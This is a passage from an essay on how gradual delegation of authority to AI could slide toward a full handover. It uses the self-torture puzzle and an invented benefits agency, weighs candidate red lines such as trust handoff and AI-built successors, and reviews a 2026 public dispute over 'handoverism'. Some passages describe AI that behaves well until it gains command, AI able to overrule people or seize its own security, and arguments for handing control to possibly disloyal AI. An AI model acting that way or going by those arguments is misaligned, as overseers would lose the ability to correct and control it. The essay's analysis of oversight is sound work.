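Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, reject the puzzle's starting point. As Tenenbaum and Raffman report it, they argue that the man can detect differences he can't feel. Suppose he tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one in words. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. Since settings 0 and 1,000 feel completely different, the percentages must change between some neighbouring settings. A change is evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more, and he should count that extra pain against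 the $10,000.

On this view, the man has an ordinary problem with a best answer. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, compares it to the economic problem of how much pollution to accept. The benefits to society justify the first units of pollution but not later ones, so the optimum is somewhere in between.

Suppose, for illustration, that each step up the dial brings 7 units of pain. The first $10,000 is worth almost 10 units to the man, and each further payment is worth a hundredth of a unit less than the one before, because money matters less to him as he gets richer. He gains until setting 300, where he is about 450 units better off than at the start. By setting 600 he has lost all of that gain, and at 1,000 he is about 2,000 units worse off than at the start.

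His first mistake is the step to 301, which leaves him one hundredth of a unit worse off. So one more step can matter, but he could hardly be expected to notice where that starts. He also doesn't need to, because stopping anywhere between 290 and 310 gets him within about half a unit of the best possible result.

Arntzenius and McCarthy's approach suits the agency well, because someone could calculate the effects of many of its apparently harmless steps. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses ten claims. If officials check one decision in fifty, they have about an 82% chance of missing all ten. If they cut the checks by a sixth, to one in sixty, the chance rises to about 85%, a change nobody would notice in daily work. After seven cuts of a sixth each, the chance is about 95%.

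Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the man may care only about how he feels now, in which case it doesn't matter that he would choose different words on another day. They also think that a person who faced just one of these choices, with no series to follow, should take the money. In their example, scientists offer a man with back pain $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he can't detect. It would be strange to refuse. But if moving from 300 to 301 is a mistake, standard theory implies that it is a mistake even when it is the only move on offer. A defender of the standard theory can reply that the mistake amounts to only a hundredth of a unit, and that nobody's intuitions about differences that small are reliable.

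Their objection about smoking is harder to answer. If each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, then every cigarette offers the same trade, however many the smoker has had. Someone who weighs each trade separately must accept all of them or none. Yet it seems sensible to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit.

Some risks from AI may accumulate at a constant rate. If each unreviewed decision in a dangerous field had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10% after 1,000 decisions and 63% after 10,000. The last decision would be no riskier than the first, so better measurement would never reveal a point where delegating another decision stopped being worth the risk. A government that wanted to accept some of this risk but not all of it would have to choose a limit.

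### Choosing a stopping point in advance

Quinn advises choosing a reasonable stopping point at the start and keeping to it. When the man reaches that point, he will prefer the next setting, but he knew that when he made the plan. Quinn thinks a reasonable plan still binds him if he correctly anticipated all the relevant facts, including his later preferences.

White chooses the stopping point using a method from another philosopher, Erik Carlson. The man ignores neighbouring settings and compares ones far enough apart for the differences to be clear, such as 0, 50 and 100. If he prefers 300 to every earlier setting on that list, but finds 350 clearly worse than one of them, he should plan to stop at 300. The agency could likewise compare arrangements several steps apart. A claimant may not care whether an official signs a decision that the AI has already made, but will probably care whether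 a person or a machine decides the claim.

Keeping to the plan is harder to justify. Michael Bratman argues that a man who planned to stop at 25 and goes on to 26 should expect to slide all the way to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why he should expect that. If he is rational, he can stop at 26 with more money and a pain he can't tell from the pain at 25, so it is hard to say what he did wrong.

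That objection seems right for one rational person. It is weaker for an institution, where whoever approves step 26 may not be in charge at step 27. Bratman's prediction of a slide is then a claim about how organisations behave, and it could be true of the agency even if it isn't true of the self-torturer.

White objects that plans can't explain the whole puzzle. Suppose the man never makes a plan, assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, and goes all the way to 1,000. He has broken no plan, but he has clearly made a mistake. Many organisations that delegate step by step are in his position. They intend to stop at some sensible point but have never said where.

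Budolfson doubts that anyone could make a wise plan at the start. The man can't tell from feeling a pain for an afternoon what it would be like to live with it for years, or how much the money would then make up for it. He learns this only gradually, and by the time he is confident about which settings are best, he may already have passed most of them.

If people fix an endpoint for AI now, they will probably put it in the wrong place because they know too little, so they should be able to revise it when they learn more. But AI systems change so quickly that there will nearly always be some new fact to justify a revision. Quinn's rule that only unanticipated facts can release the man from his plan would therefore give the agency's director little protection against a persuasive colleague.

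### Stopping without a chosen point

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the man can be rational without choosing a stopping point. His goal of living a life relatively free of pain is what they call a vague project. Writing a book is another. Reading one more newspaper article before going back to work never makes the difference between finishing the book and not finishing it, but an author who always reads one more will never finish.

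They contrast this with buying milk on the way home past seven grocery shops. Someone who has walked past six of them has to stop at the seventh. A vague project has no such last chance, because at no point must the author write or lose the book. The author only has to write often enough. A whole pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even if none of the choices in it is. It also follows that the author may sometimes go back to work when reading another article would be more enjoyable and do no harm.

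When a manager who wants the next grant of authority to the AI asks what harm it would do, the agency's director can admit that she knows of none and still refuse. Keeping people in charge of disability policy requires her to refuse some grants, even if it doesn't require her to refuse this one.

It doesn't tell her when to refuse. White gives the example of an author whose office is near a leaking nuclear plant. Typing there contributes to a vague project, but the author should obviously leave and type at home. So contributing to a project isn't always a good enough reason to act, and White objects that Tenenbaum and Raffman say little about when it is. They answer a similar worry by saying that people manage this all the time. Somebody browsing the web before writing an urgent memo stops while there is still enough time to write it. That works because one person wants both to browse and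 to finish the memo. But at the agency, one manager may answer for waiting times and another for appeals, and neither is responsible for noticing that delegation has gone far enough.

Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that the puzzle is a version of the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet if you keep taking grains, eventually no heap is left. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning, even if they can't say which grain made the difference. If Elson is right, "one more grant can't matter" is the same kind of bad argument, and we can reject it without revising the theory of rational choice.

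Andreou accepts that the man's looping preferences are rational. In *Choosing Well* (2023), which Budolfson discusses, she adds that people also sort their options into categories such as terrible and fantastic, and that these categories don't form a loop. A rational person won't end up with a terrible option when a fantastic one was available, so the man should stop somewhere in the fantastic range, even though he would still prefer the next setting. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, also distinguishes what would best satisfy the man's preferences from what he ought to do.

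Budolfson replies that the standard theory can explain these categories too, since the fantastic settings are the ones near the optimum. Whichever explanation is right, the public may find it easier to agree on categories than on an exact limit. People who would argue for years about what share of claims an AI should decide might quickly agree that a system in which no claimant can reach a person is unacceptable.

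Under White's solution, the man may take the next step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start, even if he never made such a plan. His error is to judge each setting only against the one before it, which is also how a local justification works. Under the same rule, the agency's director would have to ask whether anyone could reasonably have proposed the new arrangement in the first year, when all the alternatives were still available.

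The rule applies only if the chooser could have foreseen the situation well enough to plan for it and nothing relevant has changed unexpectedly since, a limit that matters for AI. The agency could have foreseen that signatures would become a formality, but it might not have foreseen an AI that understands disability law better than the agency's lawyers. In that case, a plan from the first year might offer little guidance.

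| Answer | Must somebody choose an endpoint? | What the agency would need |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Yes, in advance | A stated limit and a reason to keep to it |
| Arntzenius and McCarthy | No, but there is one to find | Measurements that detect very small losses |
| Tenenbaum and Raffman | No | Somebody with the power to refuse a grant that looks harmless |
| Andreou | No exact point | An agreed description of unacceptable arrangements |
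| White | No | A record of the start and of the alternatives available then |

An organisation has more reason than an individual to choose an explicit endpoint, because its members change and need a stated limit to refer to. The line will be somewhat arbitrary. Someone a day short of eighteen could fairly complain that one day makes no difference to their fitness to vote, but the law ignores the complaint because someone two days short could then make it too. In the invented example, a man who always stops at 295 and one who always stops at 305 do almost equally well, and both do far better than a man who keeps looking for the perfect place to stop. An organisation should therefore judge a line for AI mainly on whether people can tell when they are crossing it and whether it still holds after exceptions are made.

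### Candidate lines for AI

Five lines come up often in debates about how far delegation should go.

| Line | Can people observe a crossing? | Is it crossed gradually? | Can a small exception empty it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No irrevocable grants | Only by trying to withdraw one | Usually | Yes, if it covers power over other grants |
| No AI decisions to kill | Partly | Yes | Yes, if it covers lost radio contact |
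| Real human sign-off | Yes, with planted errors | Yes | Yes, if the AI picks the exempt cases |
| No successors that people don't understand | Poorly | Yes | Yes, if it covers a crucial component |
| No trust handoff | Not directly | Yes | Yes, if one system controls its own security |

A ban on irrevocable grants is hard to apply because few grants are irrevocable when they are made. In the earlier example of a faulty AI, withdrawing its authority stopped being worthwhile in the eighth year, though nobody at the agency did anything unusual that year. The agency would find this out only by regularly handing some claims back to caseworkers. The ban works best against grants that are meant to be permanent. *Types of Handoff to AIs* suggests, for example, that the United States and China might want AI systems to enforce a promise to respect each other's sovereignty forever, because neither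 trusts people to keep it. Anyone could see that such a grant broke the ban. The ban would be almost useless if it exempted an AI that decides which other grants to make, though an exception for parking permits would do little harm.

When lethal force is used, a death is easy to observe, but it may be hard to say who decided on it. An officer might begin by choosing each target, later approve a list that the AI has drawn up, and later still mark out an area where the AI may attack anything that fits a description for the next hour. A person makes a decision at every stage, but that decision determines less and less about who dies. Exceptions to the rule that a person must decide also vary in how much they weaken it. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles is a fairly safe exception, because it is usually clear what counts as a missile. An exception that lets a drone finish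 its attack when it loses radio contact is much more dangerous to the rule, because it would cover nearly every attack if the enemy jammed radios all day.

Real human sign-off is the easiest of the five to measure, using the planted errors described earlier. The number that officials catch might fall steadily over several years without any month in which sign-off stopped being real, so the agency would have to pick a minimum, such as 60 in every 100. An exception for routine claims could then undermine that minimum. If the AI decides which claims are routine and puts nine in ten claims in that group, officials will see only the tenth that the AI selects.

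This test could miss another way of losing real sign-off. One commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a president who makes every decision himself but relies on an AI for all his briefings, and suggests calling this "epistemic handoff". A caseworker who reads only the AI's summary of a file may catch a recommendation that contradicts the summary, but has no way to know if the summary leaves out a psychiatric report.

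### AI that builds its successors

A rule against AI building successors that people don't understand is attractive because a mistake could carry over into every later system, but there is no obvious way to measure understanding. Engineers may know how a model was trained and which tests it passed without being able to say how it will behave in a new situation. A company could at least score their understanding by asking them to predict that behaviour and checking the predictions. The score would probably decline gradually. An exception to the rule for one component would be safe only if the engineers understood the model well enough to know that the component didn't matter.

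A company could instead measure how much of its research is done by AI. Suppose a developer counts the share of its research projects that its AI leads under human supervision, and that share rises from zero to 30% in six months.

That is a very large change, but if the share rose evenly, it rose by only about a sixth of a percentage point a day. There was no day on which people stopped leading the developer's research, and no daily change would have been large enough to justify a meeting. Passing 50% or 90% would be just as gradual, if the share got that high. Even 100% might not be a natural stopping point, since supervisors could still understand and approve everything the AI did.

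The figure also doesn't quite measure what the rule is about. A limit on the share of projects the AI leads would stop it from leading 90% of them even if its supervisors understood every one completely, but would let it lead 5% even if those included the one change to the next model that nobody at the company could explain.

The measure can still be useful. Blood alcohol is also continuous, and countries have chosen different legal limits for it. Those limits are useful because the police can test for them and drivers know what they are. The imaginary developer could announce that it will stop and consult somebody when the share reaches 40%. But it would have to choose that number, since nothing in the measurements makes 40% a better place to stop than 39% or 41%. It would also need somebody else to do the rating, because a company close to its own limit has a reason to decide that a person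 was leading.

### Whether anybody would notice trust handoff

Trust handoff, the point at which AI systems could seriously harm or overrule people if they chose to, may matter more than any of the other lines. It is also the hardest to observe, because it depends on what AI systems *could* do. A system that has never attacked its developer might be unable to or might not have tried.

*Types of Handoff to AIs* treats trust handoff as a matter of degree. At one end, a single AI runs a company's security and could replace the whole network with copies of itself. At the other, many different AI systems from rival companies watch each other, and people are in danger only if all of them conspire. One commenter noticed that the draft also suggests people might avoid trust handoff altogether by having AI systems watch each other, so the same arrangement seems to count both as a mild form of trust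 handoff and as a way of preventing it. Two people who expect exactly the same future could therefore disagree about whether trust handoff is inevitable.

The same commenter also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that feels like handing off trust. One of the draft's authors replied by asking for better terms. The author denied that the concepts are unfalsifiable and agreed that it would be nice if they were easier to measure, but didn't address whether anybody would recognise the decision when they made it.

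That omission leaves a large gap, because a rule against trust handoff can't restrain people who don't realise they are breaking it. The commenter suggested looking instead at how much oversight there is, how carefully people have designed the checks, and how much power is concentrated in one AI. These are also matters of degree, but outsiders can inspect them.

Another option is to ban specific permissions. The draft mentions AI systems that control their own data centres and are allowed to improve themselves. Somebody at a company would probably have to grant such permissions, and would know when they had done so. The ban could miss an AI that became dangerous in some other way. It would also have to apply in emergencies, since an AI that controlled its own security for a single night might use that time to make sure nobody could take the control back.

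## What developers and their critics say the endpoint should be

A ban on trust handoff would be one endpoint for delegation, and people in the AI industry have suggested several others. By the end of November 2026, senior figures at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all said publicly that people should stay in charge. Their statements leave open how much authority AI systems could hold before people were no longer in charge, and they don't bind any company or government. They may therefore not refute critics of graduated delegation, who claim that nobody has chosen where it should stop.

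Some people want humans to govern permanently. Others would accept government by AI that was reliably aligned with human interests. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic leaves the final division of authority open and plans to widen AI's role as trust grows. Some critics think nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, because no division of authority would be acceptable once it existed.

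### The dispute over handoverism

In autumn 2026 this debate gained a term, "handoverism," for the view that humanity will, or should, hand control of its future to AI. Expecting a handover is very different from wanting one, and much of the dispute came from confusing the two.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described the expectation in a Harvard lecture on 22 October, which he adapted for OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus*. He imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and invest its money better than any human rival could, even with help from AI. Managers who step in only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong reason to stop stepping in. If the same happens in every industry, competition forces people to give up control of commerce, and markets may come to serve machines at least as much as people.

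Ball leaves open what would follow. Machines that valued people might make everyone rich, a few people might keep enormous power, or everyone might lose power. The "silent consensus" is the belief that human primacy will end in any case. Ball says people usually whisper this belief or leave it unsaid. He also warns that society could reach an outcome it dislikes even if every decision along the way was wise.

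In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) writes that an employee of a big AI lab told her permanent rule by an AI wasn't the outcome he preferred, but he couldn't see any other once superintelligence existed. He thought it much better than everybody dying. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks but says she had already found this thinking common there.

The argument became a public quarrel on 25 November, when Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026). The article cited unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, who said that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. The phrase about free will came from critics, who called this a slippery slope. A headline Axios attached to the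 article for sharing went further than the sources and referred to an "Anthropic vision" of surrendering human agency.

Mills supported the report with past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, most of which are narrower than the headline. In February he told *The New York Times* that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. The same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Mills wrote that Amodei had said AI *should* oversee research, but in the 2024 remark she quoted, he predicted that AI systems would lead research and give people orders. She also noted that he expected many cases in which people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

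A product slide made public in a lawsuit described the future the company hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", according to Mills. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. He takes it as evidence of its author's thinking and notes that the author wasn't Amodei.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The answer, as Mills reported it, didn't address what employees believe. Amodei replied on X the same day, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will. He also said that turning government over to AI was a terrible idea. He didn't discuss his earlier remarks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will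 to AI*. Mowshowitz, often a critic of AI companies, said the denial matched everything he knew of Amodei's public statements.

Mowshowitz also reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic from OpenAI in 2024, denied and disavowed the silent consensus. Leike's denial is good evidence of his own view, but it does not contradict Mills's sources, who were describing only some employees. On this evidence, some people at Anthropic probably expect or favour a handover, but nobody has shown that the company plans one or that Amodei wants one.

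Everyone in the dispute also had a commercial interest. Anthropic had listed its shares a week earlier, and OpenAI and Meta compete with it. Mowshowitz thinks the "top AI executives" in the Axios report mostly represented a position that OpenAI often promotes. Some AI leaders told Mills privately that talk of handing decisions to AI was feeding a public backlash against the whole industry, which gives them a commercial reason to disown such talk whatever they believe.

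### People keep the power to govern

The Straits Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said earlier in November that curing cancer in exchange for all "agency and control and voice in the future" would be a terrible sales pitch. In his post, Amodei doubts the claim, made by defenders of autocracy since ancient Greece, that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He says that people should refuse autocracy even if the claim is true, because legitimacy and self-determination matter more than efficiency or security. He thinks the same argument applies word for word to government by AI.

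This argument is stronger than a warning that AI will make mistakes, because it applies however good AI becomes. Even if the benefits agency's system made no errors, claimants could still object that nobody they elected had decided what counts as a disability.

Ball defends human rule on different grounds. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, he told his Harvard audience that people are entitled to keep running civilisation because they built it. He said AI systems may join the conversation, but that it remains a human one. The Salient, a conservative student magazine, also favoured human rule but thought Ball hadn't explained what makes it valuable. Its objection has some force, since having built something doesn't always entitle people to run it forever. Amodei's argument avoids this problem because it rests on people's claim to govern themselves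 now.

People could keep the right to govern and still lose real authority, as the child king did to his Vizier. Amodei distinguishes government from the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software. He says he has mixed views of such automation because it will save many lives but may also eliminate jobs, and people may prefer to do some things themselves. Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry is finding it harder and harder to keep government and automation apart.

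For example, suppose AI drives all 200,000 car journeys a day in a city. Each passenger picks a destination, and the AI picks the fastest route. If one journey in 20 is slightly quicker along a quiet street called Mill Lane, 10,000 cars a day will pass its houses, up from 500. The AI has only driven cars, and every passenger is satisfied. But Mill Lane has become a main road without the city council vote that such a change would normally require.

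The council can decide the question itself by limiting Mill Lane to 1,000 cars a day. The AI is then again doing a task within a rule that people made. So Amodei's distinction can hold even with a lot of automation, if people notice when many small tasks have settled a political question and can still decide it themselves. It fails if the council asks the same AI which streets should carry the traffic and adopts its plan every year without studying any other.

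The benefits agency crosses this line less noticeably. Deciding one claim is a task, but an AI that decides 100,000 largely settles what "disabled" means in practice, because most claims never reach a court. When the AI also writes the guidance, it is governing in any ordinary sense, although each rung looked like more automated paperwork. Amodei's principle would rule out the fifth rung if somebody asked whether it amounted to government, but a local justification doesn't require anyone to ask that.

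Supporters of a handover also cite self-driving cars. They told Mills that once statistics show autonomous vehicles are safer, it is logical for people to drive far less or not at all. That seems right for driving, where people agree on what an accident is. But accident rates cannot settle disputes over who should pay for whose safety, so this reasoning is a poor guide to them.

Amodei's hardest example is AI that builds its successors. Writing software is a task, but this software determines what kind of system people will have to control next. Amodei writes that it may improve faster than people can control or adjust to, so "we may want limits on this process". He repeats Anthropic's early November statement that it doesn't think Claude could safely develop one frontier model after another on its own, with nobody properly supervising or understanding the work. The Straits Times notes that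 he didn't say where the line should be. It adds that Anthropic reported in its share sale filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September and that each version speeds up development of the next.

Amodei also says that no single body does or should decide all these cases, and that society will settle some and governments others. This protects people against a ruler who decides everything, but it also means that no one decides on the cumulative handover. A transport ministry can approve AI drivers and a health ministry can approve AI diagnosis without either being responsible for how much is handed over in total.

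Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, is more doubtful that people can stay in charge by default. In a post on 22 November, he said society shouldn't accept a "handover" to AI. According to The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, he finds it hard to imagine people controlling unconstrained self-improvement, or a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people in every field. He thinks AI can give people more agency, but probably only if the whole industry leaves its "default path". He didn't say whether Meta was on that path.

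According to Mowshowitz, the computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested that people might keep control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become capable of endangering the world. Barak thinks the world's current course won't achieve this. Achieving it would require a cap on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

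Competition makes such a cap hard to keep. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who says opposing a handoff in principle is easy. But roon thinks embracing AI has been the best predictor of an organisation's success in recent decades, and that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original purpose. If roon is right, people who want to keep governing need rules that also bind their competitors.

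Those rules could put power in very few hands. The Harvard Salient reports that Ball would limit knowledge of advanced AI to a trusted few, and might nationalise the industry. The magazine complains that this would give a monopoly to a handful of companies, presumably including Ball's employer. Its account is hostile, but the problem is real, because "people stay in charge" could describe either a democracy or five people with an army of machines.

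### Handing over to AI that is well aligned

Scott Alexander reaches the opposite conclusion because he fears those five people. His Astral Codex Ten post *Against Against Handover* distinguishes handoverism from successionism, the belief that AI should replace humanity or override its interests. Handoverists, as he describes them, put human interests first and think that aligned AI in positions of control may serve those interests well. On this view, the state is a service provider. If robots collected rubbish more safely than people do, few would insist on human dustmen, and Alexander sees no reason in principle to treat legislators differently.

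Alexander sets out five possible arrangements. He calls the first and mildest "Kemalist AI", alluding to the Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's republic. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he starts from rulers' need for workers and soldiers. He argues that these people believe in democracy and would turn on anyone who tried to become a tyrant. If AI replaces both groups, whoever commands the military AI can seize power.

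Dividing the command doesn't solve this. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the military chiefs must all approve an order, they can agree to rule together. Requiring half the voters to approve each order with a digital key would be safer, but Alexander doubts that any country would do it. He concludes that the AI soldiers should be loyal to democracy itself and refuse to help anyone overthrow it. He admits that this would already be a handover, because democracy would ultimately depend on what the machines valued. He thinks the main difference from today's dependence on human soldiers is that it would be more final.

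The argument compares a danger that people face every year with one they face once. Suppose the people who command military AI have a 0.5% chance each year of seizing power permanently. The chance that somebody succeeds is about 39% over a century and about 92% over five centuries. Suppose also that handing command to AI carries a one-time 10% risk that its values are badly wrong, and no later risk. After about 21 years, keeping people in command would carry the greater total risk.

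The same numbers can also support delay. If ten years of research would cut the risk of bad values from 10% to 2%, and the risk of a coup during those years is about 5%, waiting would lower the total risk from 10% to about 7%. So accepting Alexander's reasoning doesn't require handing over command now. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. An AI that intends to betray people also has good reason to behave well until it has command, so a good record can't establish how large the risk of bad values is.

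Alexander next asks readers to imagine a constitutional amendment that lets an AI run for president in 2028 against four well-known politicians. He stipulates that the AI is wiser and kinder than any of them, can't lie, wants nothing for itself and holds opinions close to the voter's. Readers tend to answer that it would turn out to have a hidden flaw. Alexander thinks this avoids the question, and he is right that anyone who would still vote for a worse human candidate needs another reason. Amodei's reason is that people should govern themselves even if something else would govern better.

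Alexander could reply that people who elect an AI *are* governing themselves. That seems right for the first election, but it stays right only if voters could remove the AI four years later. An AI president that commands the army, writes everyone's news and argues better than any opponent might win every later election without cheating, and nobody could tell from the results whether voters were still free to choose someone else.

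The third arrangement keeps voters more closely involved. Each person would train an AI representative on their political views, perhaps by answering a questionnaire or naming a favourite commentator. The representatives would negotiate and vote as their owners would with better information and thousands of spare hours. Owners could overrule them at any time. Alexander offers this as a way to address two failings of democracy: corrupt representatives and voters without time to read a long bill.

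The right to overrule a representative is only formal authority, which the caseworkers who stopped reading files also had. If almost nobody uses it, no one can tell whether owners are content or inattentive. Still, millions of separate representatives would be harder to capture than one president, and a person who disliked the result could at least find out how their own representative had voted.

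In one respect, the critics' complaint applies less to Alexander's proposals than to graduated delegation. An amendment allowing an AI to become president would let the public accept or refuse a total transfer of authority, whereas an office can reach the same endpoint through a series of software upgrades without ever asking the public.

The AI Futures Project also thinks a handover could be right, but it expects leaders to mistime it. *Types of Handoff to AIs* says that humanity would ideally never make either large handoff, or would make both together once it had strong assurance. Or it might eventually let AI make the decisions while other AI systems watched it closely enough to make betrayal impossible. The group fears that leaders will instead let AI run its own data centres and improve itself while it might still be disloyal. Leaders would then refuse its help with urgent problems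 because a person must approve everything, so people would face the danger of powerful AI without getting most of the benefit.

Leaders might have a reason to take that risk if their countries were racing towards superintelligence and close to war, because they might judge that AI would manage the crisis better than they could. One commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* thought it might be sensible to give up control even with a serious chance that the AI was plotting against people, if the alternatives were worse. Someone replied that the commenter shouldn't make trusting untrustworthy AI sound normal, but acknowledged that the alternatives might be worse. The argument is dangerous because leaders partly create their own alternatives. A government that has spent ten years racing can truthfully say it has no better option, even though it had several when the race began.

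Advice to hand over decisions sooner also needs evidence of a kind that graduated delegation rarely produces. The same commenter said a full handoff of decisions would require an AI that does not seek power for itself, is wise even on questions where people can hardly check the answer, and is really trying to do what people want on those questions. The commenter suspected that the last two requirements would be harder to meet than the first. The benefits agency's AI builds its record on claims that an official could re-examine. A hundred thousand correct decisions about claims are little evidence of whether it should decide how much a country ought to spend on disabled people, since no later check will show that it got that answer wrong.

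Handing over decisions too late is usually easier to correct than handing them over too early. A leader who keeps a person in the loop for an extra year can still remove that person later, though people whom a faster system would have saved may die in the meantime. *Types of Handoff to AIs* itself accepts that a period of trusting AI without letting it decide might make sense.

### Leaving the endpoint open

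Someone who can't tell which of these futures is best may prefer to delay the choice. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in their values and behaviour improves. It considers it a much bigger step to give AI high-stakes power that nobody can take back. It says this step calls for extreme caution and wants to avoid taking it for now wherever possible, but recognises that people might make such decisions by accident.

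The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic defence of proceeding step by step in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that, in practice, good administrators compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, pick one, see what happens and adjust. Textbooks told officials to rank all their values, list every possible policy and choose the one that scored best, but Lindblom argued that nobody could do this for a complicated problem.

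Lindblom thought this was more than a concession to human weakness. People often don't know how much they value one thing against another until they face a concrete choice between them. They can also predict the effects of a small change much better than those of a large one, because they have seen similar changes before. And they can agree on a step without agreeing on where it should lead. American liberals and conservatives would have disagreed about the ideal welfare state, but both supported extending old-age insurance. Liberals wanted a stronger welfare state, while conservatives hoped the extension would reduce unions' demands for private pensions.

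All this applies well to AI. A public debate in 2026 about how people and machines should ultimately divide authority would involve systems nobody has seen, and a limit written then might forbid something harmless while missing the real danger. Claimants, unions and ministers who would never agree on an endpoint might still agree to let an AI draft letters for a year. Budolfson's point that the self-torturer learns which settings are bearable only by living with them supports Lindblom here.

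But learning helps only while people can act on what they learn. Lindblom assumed that an administrator could correct a mistake with the next step. In the earlier example of a faulty AI, correcting the mistake was worthwhile only until the eighth year. Anthropic's exception for irrevocable power is meant to address this problem, and it works for grants of power that are permanent from the start. It works much less well for grants that become permanent as caseworkers retire, because the agency never decides to make them permanent.

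Moving too fast causes similar trouble. Suppose the agency takes one step a year and the serious faults in each step take three years to appear. It learns what was wrong with the second step only in the year it takes the fifth. If it took a step every three years instead, it would know the serious faults in each step before deciding on the next. Muddling through therefore works better when the pace depends on how quickly faults appear rather than on a vendor's release schedule.

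Yehezkel Dror, in *Muddling Through—"Science" or Inertia?* (1964), argued that Lindblom's method suits a government only when its present policies are broadly satisfactory and neither its problems nor its means of dealing with them are changing much. Using AI to draft letters about disability benefit might meet those conditions, but using it to improve its own successors clearly doesn't, because the tools change from one step to the next and past experience becomes a poor guide.

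Lindblom also relied on what he called watchdogs. An official may overlook some value, but in a plural society another agency or interest group will usually defend it and force a correction. This safeguard can work, as when lawyers and campaigners eventually brought down Robodebt, but it weakens if the watchdogs delegate to AI too. If the claimants' union, the appeals tribunal and the benefits agency all rely on the same model to read psychiatric reports, they may all miss the same error.

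A defender of open-ended learning could accept these limits and use the method only for steps that people can undo. The agency would have to prove that it could still undo them, for example by returning some claims to caseworkers every year. This yearly test would cost money, and managers who have seen no failures will be tempted to cut it.

### Not building superintelligence

Mowshowitz thinks all these proposals avoid the problem. In early December 2026 he wrote that "The Plan is No Plan". He argues that most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have nothing better to offer. He says they speak warmly of democracy and hope that people, helped by wiser AI, will work something out later.

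Mowshowitz argues that once superintelligence exists, every known alternative to a handover is either worse or too unstable to last. He opposes a handover, and the only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI at all. In *AI #197*, he adds that this would be true even if researchers knew how to align such a system, which he thinks they don't. He considers it close to insane to keep building if nobody has a good plan for the best case.

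His challenge is fair when directed at people who say only that humans will stay in control. A government is unlikely to let a company build a dam just because the company opposes flooding and expects to think of a spillway later. In their reported statements, Altman and Wang say what they want to avoid but not which institution would prevent it. Barak describes a mechanism but admits that an essential part is missing.

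Not building superintelligence may be unstable too, because every company and country capable of building it would have to refrain, including those that expect to fall behind. Teslo's lab employee already thought that nobody could stop it. Mowshowitz rejects arrangements for human control because he thinks they would collapse under pressure, and a ban would have to survive much the same pressure.

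A ban has one advantage over trying to control a superintelligence. Its enforcers would be restraining companies and governments, whose abilities they roughly understand, rather than something far cleverer than themselves. If large training runs need huge data centres, inspectors can look for those, though how long that would work depends on how quickly the necessary computing power shrinks. Mowshowitz also quotes Teslo's remark that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. If many developers feel that way, a rule that bound them all would meet less resistance than their present behaviour suggests.

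AI that cured diseases would save people who will otherwise die, which is a reason not to ban superintelligence. The strength of that reason depends on how many of the cures need superintelligence. Amodei's example of a system that designs a cancer drug might not need to be superintelligent, in which case a ban could leave most of the benefit in place.

Mowshowitz's ban on superintelligence would prevent the gravest form of the problem but do little about the everyday form. Even if perfectly enforced, it wouldn't set an endpoint for the benefits agency, whose AI reached the fifth rung without being superintelligent. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue that people can gradually lose control to much weaker systems. A country could keep the ban for a century and still have no human official who knew how to decide a disability claim.

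### Opinions and commitments

None of the statements in this dispute obliges anyone to stop. This is particularly clear in Ball's case. When his team at OpenAI started its blog in August, he wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) that its posts would convey their authors' views, not the company's positions. *The Silent Consensus* carries a similar note. Readers therefore can't treat Ball's defence of human primacy as OpenAI policy, even though he runs a team there and the company publishes the essay.

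Amodei accused some rival chief executives, whom he did not name, of the same gap between words and actions. He said they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Whether a company's products reflect its slogans is a good test, and it applies to his own company too.

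| Statement | Who can change it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
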